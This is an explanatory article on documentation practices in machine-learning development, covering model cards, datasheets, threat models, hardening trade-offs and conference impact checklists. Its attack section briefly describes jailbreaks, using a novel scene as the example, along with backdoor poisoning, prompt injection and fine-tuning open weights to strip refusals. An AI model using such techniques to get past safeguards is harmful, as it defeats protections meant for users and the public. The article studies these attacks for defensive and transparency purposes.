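# Transparency during machine-learning development, and how weighing uses against misuses shapes decisions about hardening

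## What developers record, who might attack, and what hardening costs

Transparency during machine-learning development means recording, while a team is still building a system, what the system is for, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and how people might misuse or attack it. Machine learning means software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. These records, also called development-time documentation, may serve colleagues, customers, regulators or the public. They also help the team decide how far to harden the system, which means changing it so that it is harder for outsiders to fool, extract information from or turn to forbidden uses.

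Hardening a system has drawbacks, and they often affect people who never attacked it. A spam filter that catches more spam usually also blocks more ordinary mail. Developers therefore have to weigh a system's good uses against its bad ones, and nobody else can check how they did it without a written record.

### The documents

Three of the four main formats date from 2018. In electronics, even the simplest component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data used to train machine-learning models. The dataset's creators answer a list of questions, including why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains and whether the people in it consented. The datasheet is meant for both the creators and later users of the data. Creators should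 read every question before they collect anything, while they can still change course, and for the same reason Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) described the model card, a document of one to two pages that gives a trained model's intended uses, the uses it is unfit for, and test results broken down by group, such as age or sex. Their sample card for a smile detector lists cartoon effects and descriptions for blind people as intended uses, and rules out reading emotions from faces. They hoped that engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions would read the cards, and that those affected might use them to seek a remedy. The paper dealt mainly with honest mistakes, and one of its examples of an out-of-scope use is running a model on texts that are too short. A newer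 template, in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), includes potential misuse in the field for out-of-scope uses. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

Customers mostly buy AI services, and one service may combine several models. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM's research arm, models its documentation for these services on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. The supplier writes the factsheet for a customer's developer, who may know little about machine learning. The sample questions include whether the supplier checked the service for robustness against adversarial attacks. Suppliers may add test results later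 but may not remove any. IBM's governance software still includes factsheets, and IBM says validators use them to follow a model from development to production.

The system card came last. Meta argued in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that a model card gives an incomplete picture, because the same image classifier can flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. Its pilot card explained to both experts and non-experts how Instagram ranks a user's feed. AI companies then used the name for much longer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, resistance to misuse, and the models' own conduct and general abilities. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary whose writer reports skipping parts of the card,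 puts its length at 319 pages. The terms are still used loosely, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), on the next release, calls a document of more than 200 pages a model card.

Length matters because a record is useful only if somebody reads it. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a test in which 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public worked with either a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits or a long report. All three groups preferred the card, the developers and compliance experts by 58%. That favours short documents for most readers, though it doesn't show whether the card left out something a specialist would have needed. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, notes that internal documents can be longer and more detailed than public ones. It also argues for starting at the design stage, because once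 builders have written down the purpose and inappropriate uses, users and activists can point to misuse when they see it.

### Dual use and threat models

A system, capability or attack has dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is a standard example, since an owner who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it do much of the same work. Developers can change what they permit and what they block. Anthropic designed the safeguards of Fable 5.1 to block the same dual-use exchanges as those of Fable 5, but loosened them to allow some searching for vulnerabilities.

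Attacks can also have good uses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, explains that security researchers study attacks by someone with full knowledge of a system largely to test it against the worst case. A patient might use a privacy attack to learn whether a company trained a model on her records without asking. A protester might wear patterned glasses to defeat a face recognition camera. Defences that block these attacks stop the patient and the protester as well as criminals, so a decision to harden is also a decision about whose interests the system should serve. Dual-use analysis lists beneficial and harmful uses side by side, with the people who would pursue each, before the team settles on a design, a form of release or a set of defences.

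A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what they know. Vassilev and colleagues group the goals of attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, into three kinds: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker gets past restrictions on what the system will do. Attackers' capabilities range from sending queries to altering the training data or the model itself. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers, and a "gray-box" attacker knows something in between.

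Suppose a hospital puts a model online that estimates the risk of complications for patients with a particular disease. An insurer who wants to know whether an applicant has the disease could send queries and read the scores, but could not see inside the model. The hospital can make this harder by limiting the number of queries and returning "high" or "low" instead of an exact score. Those measures do not stop a contractor from slipping false records into the patient data it supplies, so the hospital also needs to check incoming data. Without a threat model, it could pay for one defence and remain open to the other attack. Research does not always help with the choice. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reports that most studies of attacks deal with inputs altered to fool a model, while practitioners worry more about tampered training data and stolen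 models.

### Six kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs this way. The attacker only needs control over the system's inputs once it is in use, not access to the training process.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or changes some of the examples a model learns from. Spam filters were among the first targets, in 2008. If an attacker sends junk mail full of ordinary business vocabulary, and the filter's owner trains the filter on it as spam, the filter may begin to discard real business mail. In a backdoor attack, a type of poisoning, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

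In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference. In the hospital's case, finding that the applicant's record was in the training set is enough to reveal the disease.

Model inversion goes further and recovers something of the training data itself. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the broader category of data reconstruction, attacks that infer the content or features of training data. If a face recognition model returns a confidence score for each name, an attacker can start from a blank image and adjust it step by step to raise one person's score, and may end with a rough likeness of that person. Because leaked personal data can bring legal trouble, Partnership on AI advises teams to document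 this kind of risk where outsiders could query a model repeatedly or examine its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user who is refused instructions for a break-in might ask for a scene from a novel in which a burglar explains the method. Jailbreaks exist only because developers restrict models to prevent misuse.

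Some companies release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Fine-tuning these weights means training the model further, for a purpose its developer may not want. A person who wants a model without refusals can train it on examples of compliance with harmful requests, using a private computer. The developer cannot monitor that computer or recall the file. Fine-tuning is a clear case of dual use, because the same technique lets a clinic adapt a general model to its own language and records.

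### Hardening and what it costs

Developers can harden a system by adding attack examples to the training data, hiding exact scores, limiting queries, or putting automated checks around the model. The image generator in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* uses such checks, called safety classifiers. One examines the written request before generation starts, another examines any uploaded picture, and a final step analyses the result before the user sees it.

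None of this makes a system safe in the way good encryption can be. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs some cryptography has, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Anthropic accordingly describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Appel says a defence should raise the attacker's costs as much as possible for the least cost to the defender. The defender usually faces four kinds of cost.

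The best-studied trade-off of hardening is with accuracy. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) reviewed the literature in *Implementing Responsible AI* and found that training a model to resist attacks may improve its accuracy when the training set is small but is likely to reduce it when the set is large. A model trained on little data tends to learn accidental features of its examples, which training for resistance discourages. That problem mostly disappears with plenty of data, leaving little benefit to offset the loss of accuracy. Differential privacy, a defence that adds random noise so that no single record has much influence, also typically lowers accuracy a little overall, and considerably more for under-represented groups.

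Appel holds that countermeasures always add costs. One of these is testing. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier work in which Port and Wilf weighed the cost of failures after a premature release against the staff time and delay of more extensive testing, for a critical system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Secrecy reduces outside scrutiny, and the harm from this is harder to measure. Meta warned in 2022 that revealing exactly how a system works could open it to attack, and Sanderson and colleagues advise designers to consider who a system should be transparent to. Both positions are reasonable, but a company can also use them to hide a weak defence. Researchers can measure how much a published description helps an attacker. Giving independent evaluators inside access can partly restore scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how four AI companies gave the evaluator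 METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. However, METR notes in its report that some supporting context is missing and that the omissions are not individually marked, so readers cannot tell where they are.

The remaining drawback of hardening is the false positive, a legitimate request, user or item that a defence wrongly blocks or flags. A false negative is a harmful one that the defence lets through. Most classifiers produce a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer picks. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier performs as follows (the figures are invented).

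| Block if the score is above | Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 9,900 | Legitimate share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 99 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Lowering the threshold cuts the false negative rate from 30% to 10% and raises the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. No threshold can eliminate both errors, because some harmless requests score as more suspicious than some harmful ones. A better classifier would reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Because harmful requests are rare, the service blocks about twenty more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. A developer may deliberately accept this, blocking requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin so that fewer harmful ones get through.

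People may judge that trade-off differently depending on their position. Mitchell and colleagues observe that in surveillance, the people watching may want few false negatives, while those being watched may want few false positives. They recommend that developers publish all the error rates, state which ones they prioritized, and explain why they chose the threshold.

The same three questions apply to face recognition, DNA synthesis and language models, although these technologies have little in common technically. What did the developers write down? Which uses and attackers did they consider? What did they harden, and who was worse off as a result?

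## Model cards and their missing security section

Developers who follow the original model card format do not have to record who might attack their model. Appel reviewed the main documentation formats in 2025 and proposed adding security questions to them. The proposal only works if developers answer the questions, and studies of existing cards suggest that many would leave them blank.

### What the original forms cover

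Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine sections.

| Section | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind, and out-of-scope uses |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and decision thresholds, with reasons |
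| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, and any processing |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms, steps to reduce them, especially fraught uses |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

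Model cards list out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. Deliberate misuse fits better under ethical considerations, where developers describe who could be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If they cannot tell, they should write that they considered the risk and that it remains unknown. A developer could discuss attackers in that section, but none of the prompts is about them. Mitchell and colleagues mention adversarial testing only at the end of their paper, as a separate tool for use alongside the cards.

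One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a classifier from Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity. The card rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals, and it reports results for comments that mention sexual orientation, gender identity or race. It does not address whether misspelt insults get past the classifier, although anyone who wants to post abuse has a reason to disguise the wording.

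Datasheets have seven sections that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Under uses, the creators list tasks the data has served, others it could serve, and tasks nobody should use it for. They also warn of anything in the data that could lead to unfair treatment or legal trouble. Gebru and colleagues wrote no questions about attackers, but some of their questions are useful for security. Creators state whether someone could identify individuals by combining the dataset with other data, whether the dataset relies on websites that may change, and whether anyone checks contributions from outsiders. An attacker could poison the dataset through a changed website or an unchecked contribution.

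Gebru and colleagues revised their questions for about a year and tested them with product teams at two large US technology companies. An early version had a section on legal and ethical considerations, but teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together. Gebru and colleagues therefore deleted the section and spread its questions across the stages of the work. Teams could avoid a separate security section in the same way.

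### Appel's proposal

Appel searched Google Scholar for work published from 2019 onwards on machine-learning documentation, machine-learning security and the documentation of ordinary software, then followed up references in the results. Appel does not report the number of papers or any criterion for including them beyond relevance, so nobody could repeat the search exactly. The main finding is that neither the model card nor the datasheet has a section or questions specifically for security. Readers can check this against the published templates, so being unable to repeat the search matters little here. Appel makes the same claim about other formats, but that goes too far, because the factsheets that Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2018 include a question about adversarial attacks.

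A tenth section, in five parts, would add the missing security information to model cards. The first part is a risk analysis, which covers how sensitive the data is, how widely the model will run, how many people have access to it and at what level, and what an attacker could gain. In the part on training and evaluation data, developers list their sources and state whether they removed suspicious examples or trained the model on attack examples, a defence called adversarial training.

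The part on model security covers changes to the model. Developers might prune it, removing components that contribute little and could hide a backdoor. They might combine several models, so that an attacker has to fool more than one, or inspect a model for tampering. They also note whether it carries a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a copy.

Model stealing and inference attacks share one part of the section because both work through the model's answers. To steal a model, an attacker can send many queries and train a copy on the replies. In this part, developers record how many queries a user may send in a given time, whether they monitor user behaviour, and whether they have ordinary protections such as logins and secure storage. In the last part, on security testing, they record whether anyone has attacked the system to find its weaknesses, and what the results were.

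For datasheets, Appel adds only four questions, each in an existing section:

- Motivation: does the dataset's purpose put it at greater risk of attack, as with data for law enforcement or financial calculations?
- Preprocessing: did the creators take measures against adversarial attacks?
- Uses: is there a list of known successful attacks on the dataset and malicious access to it?
- Maintenance: will there be security updates?

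Given what happened with Gebru and colleagues' legal and ethical questions, the datasheet version looks more promising than the model card version. Security questions placed within the work on data or testing are harder to skip than a separate section at the end of a card, which a team can skip all at once. They also come up while the team can still make changes.

Other writers have proposed different changes. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* would reframe the ethics section in terms of trustworthiness and risk management. *Building Trust* (2024) would add a statement of scope, in which developers list the weaknesses they cannot or will not fix. In its example, the card for a language model without protections lists prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the text a model reads) as out of scope. Customers would then know they have to supply their own defences. But a company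 could also use such a statement to disclaim responsibility for a flaw it should fix.

### A spam filter's security section

A public security section could help attackers as well as customers. Appel raises this risk, particularly for open-source models, but does not resolve it. Partnership on AI gives the same warning about disclosures in general and proposes keeping a detailed internal version and publishing a shorter one. The table applies both ideas to a hypothetical spam filter run by a regional email provider.

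| Part | Internal version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | The filter protects 200,000 mailboxes. Spammers earn money from each message that gets through, and anyone can open an account to test messages. Six engineers have access to the model. Its training data includes private mail. | Spammers have a financial motive and can test messages on their own accounts. The training data includes private mail. |
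| Training and evaluation data | Most examples come from users' spam reports. A report counts only if five accounts, each over 30 days old, flag similar mail. Engineers added 50,000 disguised messages. | Most examples come from users' reports, which staff screen for abuse. Training also includes disguised spam. |
| Model security | Two models, one for wording and one for sender history, must agree before the filter discards a message. No pruning, no watermark. | Two models must agree before the filter discards a message. |
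| Stealing and inference | Senders never see a score. New accounts can send 500 messages an hour, and near-identical variants trigger an alert. | The provider hides scores and limits how much new accounts can send. |
| Security testing | In March, testers got 12% of disguised spam through, mostly by putting the text in pictures. Repair due in June. | In March, testers got 12% of disguised spam through. A repair is under way. |

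The provider has good reason to withhold the five-account rule, because a spammer who knew it would open five accounts, wait a month and report a competitor's newsletters. But the 12% figure helps businesses choose between providers, and a spammer would learn little from it that a few test messages wouldn't reveal. The provider should keep the testers' successful methods internal until June, after which it could publish them.

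The public version also shows how a summary can mislead. "Staff screen for abuse" would also be true of a provider that glanced at ten reports a week, and customers could not tell the difference. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. Splitting the document in two worsens this problem unless an auditor or regulator can compare the versions.

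None of the five parts of Appel's template records the drawbacks of defences, so even the internal version omits them. The sending limit will stop a choir secretary with a new account from writing to 600 members at once, and the rule that two models must agree lets through some spam that one of them would have caught. Appel does discuss the trade-off between robustness and accuracy elsewhere in the article. The template also covers attackers' motives and access but does not require a full threat model. Adding one line for each defence, saying whom it is meant to stop and whom else it affects, would fill both gaps.

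### How developers complete the cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to the sharing platform Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so people who downloaded a model usually found some documentation. Liang and colleagues then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

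| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The model card template had no security section, and the section on limitations is probably the nearest equivalent. Fewer than one in five cards had a limitations section, and that share was falling over time. Developers described how they had trained a model much more often than how it could go wrong. Among cards with a section on uses, 8.1% warned against improper ones, including malicious use and use in high-stakes situations.

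Only the training and environmental impact sections had rising rates. In about 85% of the cards with an environmental impact section, a model-building tool had written the text automatically. Tools could also fill in parts of a security section, such as query limits or the date of the last test, but judging who would want to attack the system is harder to automate.

Those figures are four years old. More recently, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 varied Hugging Face cards and found that roughly 60% described out-of-scope uses, while over 90% covered technical matters such as the model's architecture. The two results are hard to compare because Liang and colleagues covered every card on the platform, including those of hobby projects, and grouped sentences by theme. In both, though, technical details are the best-documented part.

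Some developers may leave out security because they know little about it. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, studied what machine-learning practitioners knew about security and privacy. Almost two thirds rated security as important or very important, according to Appel's account, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers named, such as poisoning and model inversion. Awareness increased with years of machine-learning experience but was unrelated to level of academic education.

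Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The evidence is weak because they surveyed 12 people, recruited partly at a cybersecurity conference, and the result for work experience in machine learning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual limit of 0.05). It does fit with the earlier survey. A "training data sanitization" heading will not help much if the person who fills in the card has never heard of poisoning. Appel warns that the people who write the documentation may also lack the information a security section requires, and may leave entries incomplete or get them wrong.

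### What the largest developers disclose

Large companies can afford specialists, so a lack of knowledge is a poor excuse for them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. Several of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, concern attacks. A company can earn points by disclosing how it prevents theft of its model, what protections against adversarial attacks it offers to outside developers, whether it pays people who report flaws, and whether it publishes security and misuse incidents.

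| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. Among companies in both of the last two editions, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM and Writer rose. Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points in that area.

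The drop in the average from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline, because both the test and the group of companies changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, and some became stricter. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". The four companies new to the Index averaged 21.5, and without them the average would have been about 49. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which helps run the project, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and may have missed some.

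Part of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A low score doesn't prove that a company's security is weak. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what providers disclose after they release a model, says that its own low scores show only that outsiders cannot verify anything. A company might protect its models well and keep quiet about it, for the same reason the email provider hides its five-account rule. That explanation is less convincing when a company withholds its energy use or the sources of its training data, which wouldn't help most attackers much.

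*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The models averaged 26.9 out of 42 points. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest with 38. Its score shows that a developer who plans for legal duties can meet nearly all of these criteria, though one model is not enough to show that such duties improve documentation.

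### Whether documentation changes decisions

Documentation could improve the decisions of both its writers and its readers. Gebru and colleagues hope that dataset creators who have to explain their choices will reconsider some of them. Mitchell and colleagues hope that software developers will design products around a model's known weaknesses, and that organisations will compare cards before adopting a model.

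The toxicity classifier in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives some support to the idea that writing a card helps developers find faults. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have led the team to find the problem sooner, because the team would have had to test the classifier on each group to report the results. That is plausible, and the same reasoning applies to a security section that requires test results. But users noticed the fault in the first version, so the case does not show that a card led to the repair.

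The Index offers better evidence that outside pressure changes what companies publish. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for producing it. The effect depended on companies' willingness to take part, which dropped the following year. A company can also publish more without changing how it builds its models.

Liang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether model cards affect readers. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team then compared the change in downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 2.2% in the first batch of 26 models, about the same as in the comparison group. They rose by 29% in the second batch of 16, while the comparison group showed no significant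 change. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Downloads are also an odd measure of whether cards improve decisions, because a good card should lead some people not to use a model. A frank security section might well reduce downloads. The trial does provide a useful estimate of the time needed to write a card, about 40 minutes. A card with a security section would take longer, especially if the team had to run the tests first. A 2020 survey of 146 software practitioners, cited by Appel, found that lack of time was the main reason for poor documentation.

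Appel has not tested the proposed security section but suggests how to do so. An organisation would require randomly chosen staff to complete it, since volunteers would probably be more careful than their colleagues. It would then attack their systems and those of staff who had not completed the section in the same way, and compare how often the attacks succeed. It should also count the legitimate users each system blocks. A team that has to list its defences may add more of them, and its system could then resist more attacks but work worse for legitimate users.

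## Listing good and bad uses: NeurIPS impact statements and misuse checklists

Appel's security section is only a proposal, but thousands of researchers have already had to write about possible harms. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a broader impact statement on its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The organisers told authors to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

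Most authors wrote a short paragraph. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings and found a mean length of 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with a rate of 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers.

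### Statements on attacks and defences

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, examined the impact statements in NeurIPS papers on attacks against machine-learning systems and defences against them. They wanted to know why researchers in this field so rarely develop attacks that help people, such as tools that hide a face from a surveillance camera. They searched the titles of the 1,918 accepted papers listed on the conference website for "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" and "attack", leaving out "generative adversarial", the name of an unrelated technique. They inspected the 154 resulting papers and kept 91 that dealt with adversarial examples, poisoning, model stealing or defences against them. The study did not cover attacks on the privacy of training data, such as membership inference.

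The four researchers first read most of the conference's 16 spotlight papers and noted recurring assumptions. They made labels for two of these, one for the assumption that robustness, meaning resistance to attack, is good whatever the system is for, and one for the assumption that attackers are bad and defenders good. They dropped a label for the assumption that technology is neutral because they could not apply it reliably. All four labelled the spotlight papers, two of them labelled each of the other 75, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Three papers had no impact statement, which left 88.

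| What the researchers looked for in the statement | Yes | No | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 | 30 | – |
| Names no negative impact | 43 | 45 | – |
| Names a security problem as a negative impact | 23 | 65 | – |
| Names another harm to society | 13 | 75 | – |
| Gives an example of how people might use the work | 36 | 52 | – |
| Considers the ethics of carrying out the research | 5 | 83 | – |
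| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Treats attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

The most common security worry was that someone would misuse a published attack. When authors gave an example of a use, they mostly chose self-driving cars or healthcare, where hardly anybody would want an attack to succeed. If they had pictured a government camera instead, they might have been less sure that robustness is always good. Yang and colleagues, one of the exceptions, observed that nobody can restrict a robustness technique to beneficial applications.

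Albert and colleagues conclude that, if the statements reflect their writers' values, most of these researchers think more secure machine learning is good regardless of context. There are reasons to doubt that the statements do. Authors were writing for their papers' reviewers, and Ashurst and colleagues point to incentives to play down harm. Someone writing a single paragraph may also leave out a question without having a view on it. Searching titles for "robust" favoured papers that tried to make something robust. Albert and colleagues also labelled the statements themselves, although three of the four had already argued in print for beneficial uses of attacks, and they do not report how often they agreed before discussing a paper. Their result on attackers and defenders is weaker, because they could not classify 42 of the 88 statements.

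The statements are better evidence of what readers could learn from them than of what the authors privately believed. In most cases, an engineer deciding whether to put one of these defences into a surveillance system would have found nothing about when resistance to attack does harm, which is a gap in the documentation regardless of those beliefs.

Changing what researchers write may not change what they do. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) identified 446 papers that reviewers at another conference, ICLR, had flagged for ethical concerns and that later reappeared publicly after being rejected or withdrawn. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76 (17%) had changes to methods or procedures, such as added safety tests or the removal of identifying details. Researchers often made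 concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. The figures may understate the effect of the flags because they exclude projects that researchers abandoned.

### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and introduced a checklist. The programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors now had to say whether they had discussed negative impacts, which they could do anywhere in the paper. The discussion counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They also promised that answering "no" would not be a reason for rejection.

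The NeurIPS (2026) paper template covers benefits again. One checklist question is about both positive and negative impacts, and another is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The organisers reject any paper without a checklist, and authors publish it if their paper is accepted. A separate section on broader impacts remains optional. The guidance distinguishes harms from technology that works as intended, harms from wrong results, and harms from misuse. Authors should mention that a better image generator could help people make deepfakes, but they need not mention that a general method for training neural networks could let people make them faster. This exemption could probably apply to many papers on general defences.

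The answers vary a good deal. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "no", explaining that the authors discussed benefits but did not address negative impacts. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on using language models in peer review, answers "yes" and names a specific misuse, researchers arranging citations to inflate their scores. Yet in the previous answer, its authors wrote that they had identified no negative impacts on society.

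Such contradictions are common elsewhere too. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language technology conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of these checklists from a 2025 conference. Of the 1,809 in the main track, 281 contained a contradiction, such as authors saying they had documented data or software after saying they had used or created none. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks, and 17.1% of those who answered "no" gave no explanation. They take a "no" as a claim that the work carries no risk, which is too harsh because the question is whether the paper discusses risks. An author who answers "no" may only be admitting that it does not, though leaving the explanation blank is harder to excuse.

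*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises NeurIPS for moving ethics into a long checklist that readers never see, and argues that this makes the subject look like bureaucracy. Publishing the checklists lets readers see them but doesn't make ethics look less bureaucratic.

### More precise questions

An author can truthfully answer "yes" to the NeurIPS question after naming one vague harm. Security engineers use a format that requires more detail. Software teams often describe what a program should do in use cases, which are short accounts of how a person uses it to reach a goal. An abuse case describes a harmful interaction in the same way, including the attacker's aims, skills and resources. Many engineers use "abuse case" and "misuse case" interchangeably, but a misuse case usually appears in the same diagram as the ordinary uses, linked to the uses it threatens and to the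 functions that would counter it.

An online shop lets customers order with a saved card. Its development team writes a misuse case in which a thief resets a customer's password by guessing the answer to her security question. The shop could send a code to her phone instead, so the team writes another case in which the thief persuades the phone company to transfer her number. The team has begun a dual-use analysis if it also considers the customer who has lost her phone.

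In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) present a checklist on dual use for language research. They define dual use more narrowly than most, as the malicious reuse of work its creators developed without harmful intent. This excludes accidental harms, such as a translation program getting people's gender wrong, and tools whose main purpose the researchers consider harmful, such as software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes.

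The checklist grew out of a 2022 survey with 48 complete responses. Of those respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked how they prevented misuse of their work, 31.8% answered that they took no steps. People interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so researchers in general may do even less. The resulting eight questions are, in shortened form:

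- Have you stated the intended use?
- Could someone use the work for surveillance by companies or governments?
- Could someone use it for military purposes?
- Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
- Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example through disinformation?
- Have you used the available resources to limit misuse?
- Has your institution given you ethics training that covers misuse?
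- Has its ethics board reviewed and approved the work for dual use?

A checklist that names harms such as surveillance and disinformation makes them harder to overlook. But a developer of any capable language model would have to answer "yes" to all four questions about harmful uses, and would learn little about which uses to prevent. The list doesn't cover how likely a misuse is, who would attempt it or what downsides prevention would have. Kaffee and colleagues describe checklists as a starting point, and note elsewhere that limiting access can also shut out legitimate users.

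Microsoft's impact assessment template, which teams complete before they deploy an AI product, covers the people affected in more detail. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) reproduce part of its fairness section in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). For each intended use, the team considers goals such as equal quality of service and the fair allocation of jobs, housing or healthcare. It names the people affected, chooses which demographic groups to prioritise and explains what might happen to each. This section covers unfair results rather than attackers, but a team could follow the same steps for every defence to find out whom it would block.

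### Tools that help people list harms

Better questions do not help if people avoid them. In 2023, Nahar and colleagues observed a technology company where a data scientist skipped the template sections on fairness, and one team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The researchers then tested whether people would be more interested if a language model wrote surprising and severe stories about the system they were working on. In one story, maintenance software delays repairs to an accessible lift because few people use it, and a disabled employee is trapped.

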